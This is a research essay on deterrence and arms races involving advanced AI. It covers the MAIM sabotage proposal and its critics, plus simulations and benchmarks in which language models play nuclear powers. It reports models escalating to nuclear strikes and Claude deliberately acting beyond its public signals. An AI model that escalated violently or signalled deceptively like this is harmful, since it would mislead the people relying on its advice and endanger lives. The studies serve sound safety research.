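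Even an agent that knows its rival perfectly cannot be sure that the rival will keep its promises. This is Fearon's other explanation for why rational states fight. The forum post *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies both of his explanations to states racing to build AI far more capable than people, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious of the two. A state about to become much stronger may be sincere when it promises restraint, but its rival has to consider what it will do once it is stronger.

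Software might make both binding promises and binding threats easier. If B thinks that A would retaliate only half the time, A must threaten twice the damage to produce the same expected loss as certain retaliation. By making a commitment to retaliate that it can't reverse, A could halve the force that must survive an attack. But nobody could then stop A from retaliating after a false alarm. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, its operators had a minute to override the system, but trusted it.

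### The proposal for deterrence between AI powers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have proposed a form of deterrence between states developing advanced AI, rather than between AI agents. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded instead of retaliating afterwards.

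During the Cold War, both governments could recognise a large nuclear attack, so it was fairly clear what would bring retaliation. Under MAIM, a state must also judge how far it can develop its AI before a rival decides to sabotage it. Critics have concentrated on this point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear, that states could not monitor them, and that the threats might not be credible.

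AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford adds that a state might not know who had sabotaged it, or might be unable to retaliate. He also finds it unclear whether the proposal is a prediction of what states will do or a recommendation for what they should do.

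*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the view that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. On this view, capable states would probably threaten sabotage, and the right stabilising measures could turn those threats into a system of deterrence. Without such measures, the prediction about sabotage could be right and the result still unstable. If the measures can help, the lack of clear red lines is a reason to define them sooner.

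But a state could not make its line clear just by announcing it. Every state wants its rivals to slow down, so each gains by claiming that it would sabotage them early. Rivals therefore have reason to doubt the claim, as they do in the nuclear model, where an agent gains instead by appearing easy to deter.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising, but likely to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other means, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

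In the two-sided model, both sides can stop building sooner if one of them protects its retaliatory force. But protecting an AI project would act more like the missile defences that Kosygin and McNamara argued about at Glassboro, because the project is what the rival threatens to destroy. A state might consider better computer security purely defensive, while its rival concluded that only a missile strike could still stop the project.

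## 2024–2026: What simulations with language models show

Simulations in which language models play rival states give some early evidence about how AI agents interpret each other's actions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from a list of 27 actions. The nations tended to enter arms races, adding conventional and nuclear weapons, and in rare cases one used a nuclear weapon. Most of the models escalated even when the scenario began without a conflict.

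Copies of a single model played every nation, so these arms races arose without any difference in training. But the nations had different histories and goals, and the experimenters did not specify how much retaliation would deter each one, so nobody can say how much of the build-up was excessive. Later studies have mostly tested what models do in a crisis with the forces they already have.

### Forecasting a rival's next move

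In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) asked, among other things, whether models could predict each other. (Payne, of King's College London, is not Keith Payne, the critic of McNamara's method.) GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

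On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions lay on a 30-step scale from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1000), with the first use of a nuclear weapon at 450. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

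| Model | Average forecasting error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts 200 or more points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

The size of the errors is hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. A border incursion scores 50 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a model that confused the two would be off by only 50 points. Higher on the scale, a single step can be worth 150 points. The direction of the errors is easier to interpret, since GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression and Gemini tended to overestimate it.

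The worst failures came in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its most escalatory actions rose from 175 to 900 points.

In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and forecast that GPT-5.2 would choose a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won. Gemini made similar mistakes in two other games. In one, it forecast all-out conventional war (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes (725). In the other, it forecast a nuclear threat (350), but GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike (950). Before one of these mistakes, Gemini had observed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations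 for a real attack, but it still forecast restraint.

Wohlstetter had warned that leaders who expect a disaster may accept risks they would otherwise reject. Claude and Gemini had good evidence of how GPT-5.2 behaved when it could safely wait, but wrongly assumed it would behave the same way when it was about to lose.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began by accident. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5–15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher, and it told only the model that had made the move that the change was unintended. In the two games against Gemini, accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1000, which meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's own choices were still violent, since 725 already meant several nuclear strikes, but Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear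 war.

The deadlines may not be the only cause of GPT-5.2's change, because each belonged to a particular scenario and some of these scenarios pushed players towards nuclear weapons. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" to prevent the destruction of the regime. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the wording, though GPT-5.2 also escalated more in the deadline scenarios with milder wording.

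Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. After a model used a nuclear weapon, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 14 or 18 per cent of cases, depending on which of Payne's two counts we use. This low rate may reflect the scoring more than very high deterrence thresholds in the models. The rules rewarded the side that escalated further, and a player that backed down usually lost territory. Players lost military forces in nuclear attacks, but the scoring did not separately count harm to cities or people.

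### Was it mirror-imaging?

In one game, Claude kept escalating beyond its stated intentions, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude was doing it on purpose. Across the tournament, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation but went beyond them 60–70 per cent of the time at higher levels. Payne calls GPT-5.2's judgment "pure projection", because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and did not consider that a rival might be inconsistent on purpose.

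This would be mirror-imaging, but there are two other explanations. Claude had accidents too, and GPT-5.2 could not tell them from deliberate moves. Payne quotes GPT-5.2 misreading one of Claude's accidents two turns earlier, in what may have been the same game. If some of Claude's jumps were accidents, GPT-5.2 was partly right that Claude could not control its escalation.

The answer may also have come from the instructions, which described the other state's leader to the first state's player as erratic, hard to predict and dangerously tolerant of risk. If GPT-5.2 was playing the first state, it may have just been repeating that description.

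GPT-5.2's forecasts are better evidence than its comments. Its own actions averaged 78 points in open-ended games, while each of the other models averaged more than 180, so if it expected them to act as it did, it would have underestimated them. With deadlines, its average rose to 200, about the same as theirs, and the underestimate should have disappeared. Payne describes the underestimate as a feature of the open-ended games, but his table combines both kinds. Other researchers could use his published results to check whether it disappeared in games with deadlines.

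Accidents may account for part of GPT-5.2's bias. There were 46 accidents in about 650 moves. If each added around 200 points and Payne counted the result as the opponent's action, they would make forecasts about 14 points too low on average, which is a third of the 43-point bias.

Mirror-imaging does not explain Gemini's errors nearly as well. Gemini's own actions averaged about 180 points and Claude's slightly more, so if Gemini had expected its rivals to act as it did, it should not have overestimated them by much.

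The three games between copies show that similar agents can behave in very different ways. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling (125). When Claude played itself, one copy chose a series of nuclear strikes on turn 5, and the game ended on turn 7. An agent may be right to expect its copy to behave as it does, but that will not prevent war if both are inclined to escalate.

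### Acquiring weapons and accepting limits

Payne's players could not build forces, so his games do not show how many weapons a model would treat as enough. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. It covers four kinds of decision: how far to escalate in a crisis, whether to acquire nuclear weapons, how strongly to oppose another country's nuclear programme, and whether to cooperate with arms control. Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the researchers point out that models could still shape the advice those humans receive.

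Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different countries in the decision-maker's place and adding sentences that might affect the answer. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the multiple-choice options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark can only measure how models differ and how consistent they are.

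| Model | Chose not to acquire nuclear weapons | Refused to cooperate with arms control | Chose a nuclear threat or attack in a crisis | Gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 54% | 10% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.9% | 53% | 20% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 100% | 41% | 8% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 69% | 13% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 99% | 72% | 23% | 31% |
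| GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 44% | 15% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 48% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 99% | 52% | 16% | 37% |

The answers on acquiring weapons look reassuring, but all these prompts also mentioned the views of local officials, so we cannot tell how much those views influenced the models. In one example, Japan faces several threatening neighbours, and some officials object that building a nuclear weapon would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These prompts also covered only whether a country without nuclear weapons should acquire any. A model could answer no every time and still advise a nuclear power to build far more weapons than it needed.

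The models were much less willing to accept limits. GLM refused to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers, and ERNIE, the most cooperative, refused in 41 per cent. In one scenario, Russia must decide whether to join a ban on nuclear tests, and an added phrase warns that the ban might help rival states in the long run. An adviser who worried about relative strength would refuse. There was also no version of these prompts without the added wording, so the results do not show that the models care about relative strength in general.

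Having to choose between cooperating and refusing may have made the models look more stubborn than they were. In a small check, the researchers let them answer "None of the above" and suggest something else. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which real negotiators usually want too.

The eight models were also inconsistent. Only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts got the same answer in all five runs, and for 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such a model may not have a single deterrence threshold for a rival to discover. If it would attack in two runs out of five at a given level of retaliation, the rival has to decide how much risk to accept, and simulating the model only once could mislead the rival.

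The models' choices also depended on which country they were deciding for. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea but 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policies. When Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An agent that relied on a country's reputation could misjudge a government that had changed its policy.

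A model's behaviour in one test is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use them in the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the benchmark's highest rate of choosing not to escalate, but also its highest rate of choosing nuclear use. The two tests used different model versions and different formats. In Payne's games a model kept playing against an opponent that might punish restraint, whereas in the benchmark it gave a single answer.

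### How much a few words can change

Users can greatly change how a model escalates without retraining it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each version ten times, measured the average escalation score per nation, and compared two kinds of change.

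The first was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average score from 6.37 to 3.96, or by 38 per cent, and lowering it to 0.01 reduced the score by 48 per cent. The second was the wording of the instructions. Telling the model to write private notes on how to pursue objectives without provoking unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28 per cent. When the notes had to be about de-escalation, the score fell by 57 per cent and nuclear actions stopped. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less than either kind of note, reducing the average by only 8 per cent.

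Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but they tested one small model and gave the new instructions to every nation in the game, whereas a real government controls only its own agent. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in Payne's open-ended games, but this did not make its rivals restrained, and the model lost to all of them. The escalation score also does not measure whether a nation achieved its goals or deterred an attack, so a nation that left itself defenceless could score very well.

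These results also make inspection less useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on verification, and that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If adding fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation score, a government inspecting its rival's model would also need to see the instructions and settings, and know that they wouldn't change.

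Developers have since released newer models than any these studies tested, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. Researchers would have to repeat the tests to know whether the patterns persist.

### An experiment on thresholds

A more direct experiment would give each player a threshold, let both build forces, and compare what they built with what they needed. Suppose an attacker gains 100 points but loses 2 points, 1 point or half a point for each enemy unit that survives to retaliate. The thresholds are then 50, 100 and 200 surviving units. A program would randomly assign one to each player. Each player would be told only its own threshold, but both would know that the three were equally likely.

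The players would then build for ten rounds. In each round they would see the rival's current force, estimate its threshold, forecast how many units it would have next, and buy or scrap units of their own. Every unit would reduce its owner's payoff, and being attacked would reduce it far more. At the end, the program would pick one player at random and give it the chance to attack. Since only one side could attack, neither would have a reason to strike first out of fear.

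The experimenters would need to separate a mistaken estimate from a deliberate safety margin. Suppose B's threshold is 100 and B has 240 units, each of which can destroy half of one of A's units. A then needs 220 units (100 + 0.5 × 240). If A estimates the threshold at 150 and builds 300, it has 80 too many. The wrong estimate explains 50 of them, and the other 30 are either a safety margin or bad arithmetic. In some games the experimenters should tell A the true threshold, so that misjudging it can't explain any excess.

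This design also tests for mirror-imaging. The program assigns the thresholds independently, so A can't infer anything about B's threshold from its own. If players with a threshold of 200 estimate their rivals' thresholds to be higher than players with a threshold of 50 do, they are mirror-imaging. The players have to know the odds of each threshold in advance, because otherwise A could reasonably treat its own as evidence of which thresholds are common.

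Assigned points cannot show what values a model has acquired from its training. A second version would therefore describe the losses in words, such as the shutdown of an agent's copies or the failure of its task. The experimenters would first find each model's threshold by repeatedly offering it the chance to attack at different levels of retaliation. Because models are inconsistent, the experimenters could define the threshold as the level at which the model attacks in half the runs. They would then ask each model to predict other models' choices.

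Psychologists already use a similar method. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 participants alternated between making their own choices and predicting someone else's. *Inferring Hidden Motives* correlated the preferences behind each participant's choices with those behind their predictions, and found no significant sign that people projected their own preferences onto others. A sample that small could have missed a weak tendency. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 independent pairs of observations, many more than Payne's 21 games could provide for any one model.

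The second version should include copies of the same model, the same model with different further training, and models from different developers. Suppose one model's threshold is 60 and another's is 140, and each assumes the other is like itself. With k at 0.5, the first builds 173 units and the second 227. With correct estimates, they would have built 227 and 173 instead. The total is 400 either way, so looking only at the total would miss the error. But the first model would have 60 units left after an attack, when it needs 140 to deter its rival.

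The players should not know each other's names. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to favour the name of the model they believe they are, which could affect how much they trust a rival with the same name. The experimenters could instead tell some players that they face a copy and others that they face a different model, and this would be false in half the games. They could then separate the effect of facing a copy from the effect of believing that the rival is one.

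Researchers should run the games both in the language of nuclear war and in plain language about units and losses, and leave out descriptions of an erratic rival. They could test whether a model can tell absolute and relative sizing rules apart by having it play scripted opponents that follow one or the other. People should play the same games, because the important comparison is between the models and the officials who would otherwise make these estimates.
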